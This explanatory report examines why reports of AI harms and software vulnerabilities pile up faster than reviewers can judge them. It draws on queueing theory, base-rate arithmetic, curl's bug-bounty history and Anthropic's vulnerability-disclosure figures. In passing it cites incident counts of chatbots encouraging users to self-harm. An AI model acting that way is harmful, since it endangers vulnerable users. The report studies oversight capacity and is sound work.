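# When AI harms are flagged faster than anyone can judge them

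## How a flag becomes a decision, and why queues form

Software companies, scientific journals, regulators and the operators of AI chatbots all run systems for detecting problems. Each system begins with a flag, which is any signal from a person or a machine that something may be harmful or wrong. A flag becomes a report when it reaches a body that people expect to deal with it. Someone there has to work out whether the report is true and what should follow, which usually takes far longer than raising the flag. Software can now scan millions of conversations or lines of code in a day, but people still review the results one case at a time.

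### From flag to closure

A report passes through five stages: detection, triage, adjudication, remedy and closure. Conversations in which a ChatGPT user seems to be planning violence are a convenient example, because OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles them.

Detection is mostly automatic. According to its *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI uses classifiers (programs that score text for signs of a given harm), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known material, and it also takes reports from users and outsiders. Some harms never raise a flag, sometimes because each message looks harmless on its own and the harm shows only in the pattern across several conversations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI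 in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It adds that the signs of one incident may be scattered among a model's developer, a cloud provider and the company whose product uses the model, so nobody sees all of them.

Triage is a quick sorting of reports by credibility and urgency, before any full inquiry. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the report, give it a low priority or pass it up for closer review. A low-priority report may then wait indefinitely without anyone rejecting it. The number of reports slows this stage too. Sidhu and colleagues describe checking alerts as a significant burden on human operators. They also find no standard way of classifying AI incidents, which suggests that a report passed from one organisation to another may need to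 be sorted again.

Adjudication means deciding whether a report is true and what should follow from it. OpenAI reserves in-depth investigation for a limited subset of cases, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. These experts are scarce, and they sometimes disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers to people in distress agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Settling a disagreement takes at least one more reading. An investigator may also have little evidence to examine if the company keeps few logs, perhaps to protect its users' privacy.

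The remedy is the step that ends or repairs the harm, such as a patch, a retraction, a ban or a referral to police. OpenAI can close an account itself and look for the user's other accounts. When it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police, and the case joins a queue that OpenAI does not control. Software flaws often stall at this step too, because an outside researcher can prove that a flaw exists but only the program's maintainer can issue the fix.

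At closure, someone records the outcome, tells the person who made the report and deals with any appeal. A successful appeal undoes the decision. The date of closure can be uncertain. The European Commission's template for serious AI incidents asks for an "end date", which Sidhu and colleagues point out could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The difference affects the size of a backlog, which here includes both reports that nobody has adjudicated and reports that somebody has adjudicated but nobody has remedied.

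### Three ways in which AI adds to the load

AI systems cause harms, for example when a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm. They also find harms, many of them unrelated to AI, such as a threat that a person typed or an old software flaw. And they write reports for people, since anyone with a suspicion can ask a language model for a finished complaint or a technical account of a bug. These roles call for different responses. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice needs changing, while a detector that finds a genuine threat has worked as intended. A machine-written report needs checking because it may be accurate or invented.

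The same people nevertheless handle all of this work. In one morning, a safety team at an AI company may open a user's complaint about the chatbot's advice, an automated alert about a customer's account and a bug report that a language model drafted. Someone has to read each one, check the facts and decide what to do. The roles can also overlap, as when one AI system monitors another and writes up what it finds.

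The recorded number of harms caused by AI has risen steeply. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) used figures from the AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from news media and is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. They extended the series statistically to 2030 and projected around 1,000 a month in a middle scenario, more than 2,500 in the worst one, and a decline if regulation is strong. They expect reports about general-purpose AI to exceed what supervisors can investigate. They see a precedent in European data protection, where the authorities' limited ability to cope with requests has weakened the rights that individuals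 gained in law.

Such counts are a poor measure of harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a total can rise because people report more, because more people use AI or because each use does more harm. A single record can also cover many harms. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that those 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, because a few entries concerned whole groups of users. The number of reports matters for a reviewer's workload but may be nearly irrelevant to public safety.

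### Four flagging systems

Most of the evidence on backlogs comes from four kinds of system. In post-publication review, readers raise doubts about the results in a scientific paper, on public sites such as PubPeer or in letters to the journal. The journal's editors, often with the authors' university, decide whether to correct or retract the paper.

Bug bounties are payments that companies and some open-source projects offer to outsiders who report security flaws. Staff or volunteers try to reproduce each flaw and then repair it. Programmes commonly ask for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and allows time to fix the flaw before publishing it.

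Incident reports are accounts of accidents, and sometimes near misses, that operators or members of the public send to a regulator or database. Aviation and medicine have long relied on them. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require some AI companies to file them, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 2027.

A provider's abuse queue holds the conversations and accounts that an AI company's own detectors, or its users, have flagged for possible misuse. Review outcomes range from dismissal to a ban or a call to the police. Outsiders see little of this process. For example, OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline to compare them with.

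### Why reports pile up

A body's capacity is the number of reports it can adjudicate or remedy in a given time. Suppose 120 reports arrive each day and the staff can settle 100. The backlog grows by 20 a day, so after a year 7,300 reports are waiting. If the staff take them in order, the next report to arrive waits 73 days. A year later, the wait is 146 days.

Raising capacity to 120 reports a day at the end of the first year would stop the backlog from growing but leave it at 7,300. To clear it within another year, the body would need to settle 140 reports a day. Rejecting one report in six on arrival would have prevented the backlog, but any important reports among those rejected would have been missed.

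Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, relates backlog, arrivals and waiting time. It states that L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the average rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one spends there. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that the law holds because an item waiting in a queue adds to both the count and its own waiting time. The total number of days that all reports spend waiting in a year, divided by the number of days in the year, gives the average backlog. The same total divided by the number of reports gives the average wait. A regulator that receives 50 reports a day and has 1,500 open on average therefore keeps each one for an average of 30 days, regardless of its published target.

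The law holds for any order of service. Handling the gravest reports first shortens their wait and lengthens the wait for minor ones, but it reduces the average only if grave reports are also quicker to settle. The law is also exact over any finite period, though the result can mislead when the backlog is growing. In the example above, the average backlog during the first year is 3,650, which divided by 120 arrivals a day gives an average wait of about 30 days within the year. A report that arrives on the last day, however, will wait 73 days. An overloaded body that publishes its average waiting time to date will therefore understate how long new reports will wait.

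Waits can grow long even when capacity exceeds the arrival rate. The simplest model of this, called M/M/1, has a single server and jobs that arrive at random moments and take random amounts of time. The load, ρ, is the arrival rate divided by the capacity, μ. *Elementary Queuing Analysis* (Bestavros, 2003) derives an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) jobs in the system and an average time in the system of 1/(μ(1 − ρ)) per job. The table applies these formulas to one investigator who takes an average of one working day per report.

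| Load | Average number of open reports | Average working days from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 95% | 19 | 20 |
| 99% | 99 | 100 |

Raising an investigator's load from 80% to 90% of capacity adds more open reports than raising it from zero to 80%, because reports arrive unevenly. An investigator can't save idle time on Monday for a busy Thursday, so only spare time after a burst can clear the backlog. At half load, the investigator has enough spare time to empty the queue quickly. At 90% load, only a tenth of capacity is free, and new bursts tend to arrive before the investigator has cleared the old ones. The number of open reports then swings widely, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 around an average of 9. *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026) recommends a load ceiling of 80–85% wherever short waits matter, which suggests that a review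 team is about the right size if it sometimes has nothing to do.

Waits on real teams can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. At the same load, waits are shorter when several reviewers share one queue and longer when reports arrive in clumps, such as after a news story or the release of a new scanning tool. If arrivals permanently exceed capacity, as in the example of 120 and 100, the formulas no longer apply because the queue keeps growing instead of settling around an average.

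### Why most flags for rare harms are wrong

The contents of the queue matter as much as its length. They depend on the base rate, which is how common the real harm is among everything that a system checks, and on precision, which is the share of flags that turn out to be right.

If ten million chats contain 100 real threats, a detector that catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chats will find 90 threats and miss 10. It will also flag about 10,000 harmless chats, so 90 of the roughly 10,090 flags will be correct, a precision of 0.9%. At five minutes a flag, reviewers will need about 840 hours to find those 90 threats.

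In general, if b is the base rate, r the share of harms caught and f the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, precision equals br / (br + (1 − b)f). When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In the example, catching every threat would raise precision only to 1%, while cutting the false-flag rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 8%.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. For two-thirds of alarms to be genuine, even a detector that catches all 20 of those records can wrongly flag at most one harmless record in 100,000. With 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, precision is about 2%,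 and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about alarms. Reviewers of a low-precision queue can therefore miss true reports even when they have time to read them.

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common attacks are where it runs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. The defence's precision is 47.6% when one interaction in 100 is an attack, but 8.3% when one in 1,000 is. Checking only high-risk moments, such as large bank transfers, raises precision because attacks make up a larger share of the interactions checked.

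Published test scores often hide this. *SITO* (2026) notes that precision on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items reveals little about how many wrong flags a moderator will meet when harm is rare. A fairer test fixes the number of false flags and measures what each detector still catches. In *Iris Content Guard* (2026), the best detector caught 78.6% of harmful requests when set to flag at most 5% of safe ones. A DeepSeek model with almost the same F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, caught 46.6% at the same limit. Even a 5% limit is loose for a large service, because it would allow about 500,000 false flags on the ten million chats above.

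Measurements from live conversations support this arithmetic. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of them work. A language model read each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. In a random sample of 600, clinicians found six real cases. The model had flagged all six and correctly left 99.2% of the rest unflagged, but it had also flagged five harmless conversations, so 6 of its 11 flags were right. With only 11 flags, the true precision could be well above or below half. The 1% base rate is also high, as one would expect of a mental health service. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the same error rates held at that frequency, about one flag in 18 would be right.

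The audit also links precision to review capacity. In September 2025, one alarming reading out of four was enough to flag a conversation. Clinicians reviewed 276 flagged conversations that Ash's own safety classifier had not caught and found 45 real cases. For the December batch, Stamatis and colleagues required three alarming readings out of four, and clinicians found 35 real cases in the 68 conversations they reviewed. The stricter rule probably missed few at-risk users who had not received crisis resources. The audit had found none among 318 September conversations with only one or two alarming readings, although a sample of that size cannot exclude a rate of nearly 1%. Few institutions have checked cases below their own cut-off in this way.

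### Five views of what to do

Proposals for dealing with backlogs fall into five groups. The first holds that too many weak reports get in, so receiving bodies should make filing harder or more expensive. The second holds that too few people are paid to judge reports and fix the problems they reveal, so the money should go to reviewers and maintainers. The third would have machines judge reports, because hiring can't keep up with the speed at which machines flag harms. The fourth would keep the reviewers but have institutions act on less proof than they now demand. The fifth holds that most reports don't need a verdict, because they are useful for the patterns that emerge when someone reads many of them together.

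## The view that too many weak reports get in

Open-source maintainers and bug bounty managers argue for stricter intake because weak reports take up too much of their time. A language model can write a plausible security report in minutes for almost nothing, while the people who receive it may need hours to refute it. The sender spends none of those hours and so has little reason to check a finding first. If filing took more money or effort, or put the sender's reputation at risk, people with nothing real to report would stop.

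The fullest record comes from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with roughly thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, has published figures on its security reports for years. In July 2025 he wrote that three or four of the security team's seven members worked on each report, for 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl, all of which one false report could use up.

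In 2024 the team could dismiss most bad reports within minutes, but Stenberg found that long, polished ones took longer. Language models have made such reports easy to produce. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quoted an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, the engineers' time to review them came to $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including any fixes.

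### Ways to raise the price

The simplest filter is to stop paying for reports. Curl's average reward up to October 2024 was $1,220, so a reporter who was right one time in twenty could expect $61 per report, a good return on a few minutes' work. Ending rewards removes that motive without charging anyone, but it also drives away some skilled researchers who live off bounties.

A deposit, which the project returns if the report proves true, also lowers the expected gain from reporting. A deposit of about $64 would wipe out the expected gain for the reporter who is wrong 19 times in 20, while a researcher who is right half the time would still expect about $578 per report. But a user who stumbles on a flaw and wants no reward could only lose money. Stenberg turned the idea down in January 2026, partly because it would keep out some people with genuine findings and partly because international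 payments, refunds and complaints would create more work. He did not rule out needing it later.

Other filters require effort from the reporter. The CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software such as Kubernetes, advises reporters to send a working proof of concept, which is code that triggers the flaw. Maintainers will give low priority to reports that lack one. The foundation's contributors have received proofs that do not compile, and others that attack a copy of the code instead of the program. The rule can also burden honest reporters, since some AI models refuse to write exploits and the reporter must then write one by hand.

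A published threat model sets out which attacks a program should withstand and which kinds of bug do not count as vulnerabilities. For instance, if only an administrator can run a program, the damage an administrator could do with it is not a vulnerability. curl documented such an exclusion after a series of reports about users inserting line breaks into their own requests, which curl mostly does not try to prevent. Reporters, or their AI tools, can check a finding against the threat model before they send it. The CNCF also recommends a written scheme for ranking reports and objective criteria for abuse, so that maintainers can move repeat offenders down the queue.

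Reputation scores are supposed to penalize people who send bad reports. HackerOne, the platform that hosted curl's bounty, lowers a reporter's score when a project rejects a report as not applicable. Stenberg found this only a mild threat to regular reporters and pointless against newcomers, who can open another account the next week. It also gave reporters a reason to argue that their reports should be closed as "informative" instead, which carries no penalty. He later asked platforms to offer rate limits and a minimum account age. These would slow down someone who keeps opening new accounts, but would do little against a thousand people who send one report each.

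### curl before and after its bounty

curl's bounty opened in April 2019. By October 2024 it had drawn 477 reports, of which 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs and 65% described neither. At that point Stenberg considered it an undisputed success.

The following year, the team received more invented reports, which maintainers call AI slop. These reports described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*, counted 181 reports in 2025, up from 86 in 2024. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] November 28, 2025*, put the number of slop reports at 28 so far that year, up from six in 2024. The share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen from almost 13% to below 6%.

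Those percentages imply about 11 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2024 and eight in the first eleven months of 2025. The number of true reports had hardly changed, while the number of other reports had risen from about 75 to more than 130. Only 28 of these were obvious slop, so a filter that caught nothing else would have removed just a fifth of the 2025 reports. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who sent the rest.

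curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. It also left HackerOne for the reporting form on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stenberg suspected that money explained much of the flood. HackerOne's own figures complicated this, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen flat or slightly falling numbers over the same year.

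Reports dropped sharply in February. Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that some slop still reached the new inbox, which offered no money. He could not tell whether reports had dropped because rewards had ended or because senders had not found the new address. GitHub's form did not let the team publish rejected reports, label them or discuss them out of the reporter's sight, so on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

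The number of reports then rose again, but without the low-quality ones. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reported in April that slop was no longer a problem, that almost every reporter now used AI, and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%. Reports were now arriving at a rate of one every 20 hours, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*.

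| Period | Reports to curl per week | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 1.7 | 15% |
| 2025 | 3.5 | below 5% |
| April 2026 | 8.4 | 15–16% |

Ending the bounty probably explains only part of the improvement in reports. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools also helped. Report volume doubled after the rewards ended, which shows that money was not what kept most reporters coming. Stenberg had already observed in 2025 that many people who sent worthless reports sincerely believed they were helping.

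### Less junk, more work

The maintainers' load grew as the reports improved. In May 2026 Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and spending almost all his working time on them. He was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had voiced concern about it for the first time. By October he estimated that a report took hours to days to assess, and that better reports took longer. The team can dismiss an invented crash once they try to reproduce it and fail. A real crash is usually quick to fix, but the team also has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it, how serious that would be and which versions it affects.

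Even a perfect filter against baseless reports would not have brought the load back to its old level. Before November, about 15% of the year's reports described vulnerabilities and about 43% described ordinary bugs. At one report a day, those two groups alone would come to more than 200 a year, which exceeds the 181 reports of every kind that arrived in 2025. A stricter filter would have to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. The team spends its hours on that judgement, and Stenberg finds AI tools weakest at it.

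curl therefore turned to harsher measures. It accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers rested and went back to improving the program. The avalanche they feared in August did not come. Stenberg (2026) counted seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, and the rate was still low in the middle of the month.

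The relief did not last long. On 14 October curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities at once. One of them, among curl's worst in years, could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had reported it in September. Since 26 October curl has asked reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker and to keep only more serious ones private. Stenberg explained the change by saying, "We aim to not drown," and hoped that outsiders would share the work. He conceded that the change does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix.

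Anthropic runs a scanning service for open-source projects, which curl had asked to join. In November the service sent the curl team 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and judged three not to be bugs at all. In the remaining case, the proposed fix would have created the weakness it was meant to remove. Every finding came with code to reproduce it, so requiring a working reproduction would have stopped few if any of them. Such code shows that a program misbehaves, but someone still has to judge whether the misbehaviour endangers anyone.

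By then the team had raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. The higher bar also filters reports, harmless findings as well as false ones, but curl can't raise it as far as it likes. Each recognised vulnerability gets a CVE number, a public identifier that prompts users everywhere to update. A reporter whom curl refuses can appeal to MITRE, an organisation that oversees the numbering. One did so in February 2026, and Stenberg had to explain the same decision three times before MITRE upheld it in late June.

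By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. It published nine in all of 2025 (Stenberg, 2025, *A curl 2025 review*).

### Google's freeze and the Linux Foundation survey

Google still had a problem with junk reports in October 2026, when it suspended rewards for reporting flaws in its open-source software. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that the programme had paid up to $31,337 for the most serious findings and that, by Google's account, the vast majority of automated submissions were not valid. Google plans to redesign the programme and give an update in the first quarter of 2027. Its other reward programmes remain open.

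The contrast between Google and curl fits the claim that rewards attract careless reporters. By October, curl had not paid rewards for eight months and received little slop, while Google was still paying and received a lot. But the comparison is loose, because Google has not published a rate of confirmed reports to compare with curl's, and the two may attract different reporters for reasons other than money.

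Junk also arrives as proposed code changes, known as pull requests. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that respondents estimated about one in four incoming changes to be low-quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers ranked burnout as their main worry. These are impressions from a small sample, and the question did not separate bad code from good code written by AI.

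Formal rules are still uncommon. About a third of projects have a policy that allows AI-assisted contributions, and a tenth ban them. About a quarter of maintainers have no check for such code. Zorz also reports that one contributor in five never discloses using AI, which makes a ban hard to enforce.

curl has had much less trouble with pull requests than with security reports. About 200 automated jobs build and test each proposed change, and maintainers need not look at it until the tests pass. This filter costs an honest contributor almost nothing and does not depend on who the contributor is. Security reports have no equivalent, since no test suite can tell whether a strange behaviour is dangerous.

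### Whom the filters keep out

Critics of stricter intake object that it also stops true reports, especially from newcomers. By October 2024, curl had made 69 reward payments to 27 people. The five most successful received 44 of them, so a programme open only to those five would have lost 25 paid findings, more than a third of the total. Those five were once newcomers too. Most reports to curl still come from first-time reporters, and some valid ones begin when an ordinary user happens to notice something odd.

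Victims are in a weaker position than newcomers. Someone whom a chatbot has encouraged to self-harm may be unable to reproduce the conversation, because the same words can produce a different answer the next day. That person will probably file only one report, so a reputation score is no use, and a deposit would make them pay to report harm done to them. curl's figures are little help in judging such cases, since they come mostly from people who went looking for flaws. Requirements like these also make no sense for reports that the law requires.

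The closure in July gives some idea of how many true reports a filter can lose. At May's pace, about 30 reports would have arrived that month, four or five of them describing real vulnerabilities. If reporters had only held these back, there should have been a surge in early August, but the first week brought the usual seven. Stenberg noticed no similar lull on other projects' security teams. Some reporters may have given up, which would have left the flaws they had found in place for longer. He knew of no attack that the closure had made possible, but thought it was too early to be sure.

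Defenders of filters reply that an open queue loses true reports too. Reviewers who mostly see false alarms come to expect them, as Axelsson warned about intrusion detectors, and a true report that waits weeks behind worthless ones does users little good. Defenders can also point out that true reports to curl multiplied after its bounty ended, as Stenberg had hoped when he predicted that the best researchers would keep reporting. But better AI tools arrived at the same time, so nobody can say how many more reports would have come in if the bounty had continued.

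Some filters do less damage because they leave reporters another way to submit. Under curl's October rules, a reporter who is unsure how serious a flaw is can still send it privately and let the team decide. The CNCF advises maintainers to put unproven reports at the back of the queue instead of refusing them, although if the queue never empties, those reports may never be read. curl also publishes the reports it rejects, so outsiders can look for any that were rejected by mistake. Outsiders can't check the reports that people never wrote because a fee, a score or a closed form put them off.

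## The view that too few people are paid to judge and repair

Stricter intake doesn't stop true reports from piling up. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau about the security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. About two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. The number rose to around ten a week over the following year, entirely because of AI slop, and then to between five and ten a day from January 2026. Most of the newest reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

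People who see a shortage of paid staff think the kernel's experience is typical. The open-source developer Frenck argues in *Open source was not ready for AI-speed contributions* that a better report still needs triage, discussion, a patch, a release, an advisory and judgement. Alpha-Omega's guide for maintainers, *Handling Your First GHSA*, reports 88,601 CVE records published in 2026 by 29 October, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Many concern open-source projects, where mostly unpaid volunteers check the report, write the fix and ship the release. Supporters of this view want those people paid, either by whoever finds the flaws or by the companies that profit from the software.

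### Anthropic's disclosure funnel

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic held this model back from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes the results on a dashboard.

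Each case begins as a candidate, a crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model has found. One of six outside security firms may then reproduce the problem, judge whether it is real and how serious, and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic may instead send the finding to the maintainer directly, without that check, as some maintainers ask it to do. The table gives the counts that Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November, with the share that passed each stage.

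| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of confirmed |
| Reported directly, without review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
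| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

The firms rejected only about one in 17 of the findings they reviewed, so invalid findings account for little of the shrinkage. Five in six candidates have had no outside review. Another 4,147 findings have passed review but have not been reported. Some duplicate known bugs, but Anthropic says many are waiting because capacity is limited. Maintainers have patched one in eight of the reported flaws, or 1.7% of the original candidates.

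By 22 May, 1,596 flaws had been reported to 281 projects, and 97 of those flaws had patches, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. At their average pace since May, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them all, even if no further reports arrived.

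Anthropic's own queue has also grown. In June, when it had 23,019 candidates, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that reporting them all would take 2.4 years at the pace up to then. By November, reporting the candidates still unreported would have taken more than four years at the average pace since May. Many would fail review or turn out to be duplicates, so the real wait should be shorter.

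### What the counts leave out

Some patches are missing because patching takes time. By industry convention, whoever finds a flaw usually waits 90 days before publishing it, and in May most maintainers were still within that period. Delay explains less now, because even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later, unless many were duplicates.

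The count leaves out some patches, and the size of the undercount is unknown. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, explains that some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for the patch with Claude. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes a harsher view of the programme and counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That figure is probably too low, because Anthropic reveals most details of a finding only after its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, had itself traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic by the time of that count.

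The reviewing firms decide which findings count as "confirmed", and maintainers may disagree. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates as confirmed, along with bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model. VulnCheck finds it odd that the confirmed share rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while Anthropic was marking more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. Both can happen under this definition, since a duplicate is still a real bug. The confirmation rate therefore doesn't measure how many reports will be worth a maintainer's time.

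A bug's severity is even less certain than whether it is real. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094, or 62%, as high or critical. A maintainer who relied on the model's ratings would have prioritized many less serious bugs.

### How the queue moves

A process with several stages can finish cases no faster than its slowest stage. Between 22 May and 2 November, Claude models produced about 91 new candidates a day, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three. Suppose Anthropic had hired enough reviewers to send 42 reports a day. If maintainers had still patched three, users would have been no safer, and the number of unpatched reports would have grown by 39 a day instead of 18. Better reports might have sped up patching a little, but most of the extra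 spending would have gone toward moving cases from Anthropic's queue to the maintainers'.

Anthropic can also move work to maintainers without hiring anyone. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) named human validation as the company's bottleneck. The new service, OSS Scanner, avoids that step by sending findings, without human review, to projects that opt in. The projects then validate the findings themselves, as curl's team did with its 45. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

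At Drupal, a free system for building websites, the backlog has moved between stages of the work several times. From mid-2026, a grant paid for engineers to help its volunteer security team. *256 Advisories in Five Months* (2026), by Tiffany Farriss of the Drupal Association, reports that the team published more advisories between June and October than in the previous 30 months. Farriss credits the decision to fund the complete workflow, which kept the surge of discoveries from piling up with the volunteers. Finished fixes must still be packaged into a release before users can install them. Jason (2026), in *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall*, describes how branching, testing and packaging now complicate these last steps.

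After a fix is released, users still have to install it, and adding reviewers or maintainers does not shorten that step. In late November, Drupal confirmed that attackers were exploiting a critical installer flaw that Anthropic's scanner had found. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it (Kovacs, 2026, *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks*).

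### Why some maintainers asked for fewer reports

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow its disclosures so that they could design patches. The request makes sense because, by convention, finders may publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if no patch exists. A project that finishes one serious fix every two weeks will finish about six in that time. If it receives 20 reports at once, attackers may be able to read about the other 14 before they are patched.

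Finders have some room to adjust. Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy commits it to pacing its reports to maintainers and suggesting fixes where it can. Garrity found a further 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress, and counted ten findings in June that Anthropic had not revealed after 90 days.

Slower disclosure can leave users exposed, because an attacker with a similar tool could find the same flaw. Tarreau's team was getting duplicate reports every day, with two different people reporting the same kernel bug, which had never happened before. Holding a report back therefore protects users only if the maintainer would not have used it to fix the flaw sooner. That is risky to assume for a serious flaw, because maintainers seem to put those first when they can. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported,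 but only 22 of the other 1,066. A finder that wants to ease maintainers' load could hold back the minor reports and send the serious ones at once.

### Owners and volunteers

Patching goes much faster when the people who receive a finding own the code and are paid to maintain it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Companies using Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day in Anthropic's open-source programme.

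Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership. A company can change its own program as soon as it has a fix, whereas an outsider who finds a flaw has to persuade a volunteer, usually in private and with a deadline. Firefox is itself open source, so the licence matters less than whether a project has paid staff.

The comparison makes the companies look somewhat better than it should. Anthropic has not said how many customers made the 2,100 patches, how serious the flaws were or how many other flaws the customers left unpatched. A business may also patch an internal tool that nobody else uses, while a maintainer of a popular library must avoid breaking thousands of programs that depend on it. Still, few of these differences apply to Firefox, which has a huge number of users.

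### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tested whether a finder could do more of the work before contacting volunteers. Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe the pilot, called Codename MDASH, in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. It reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects, including the image processor ImageMagick and Netty, a library for network programs.

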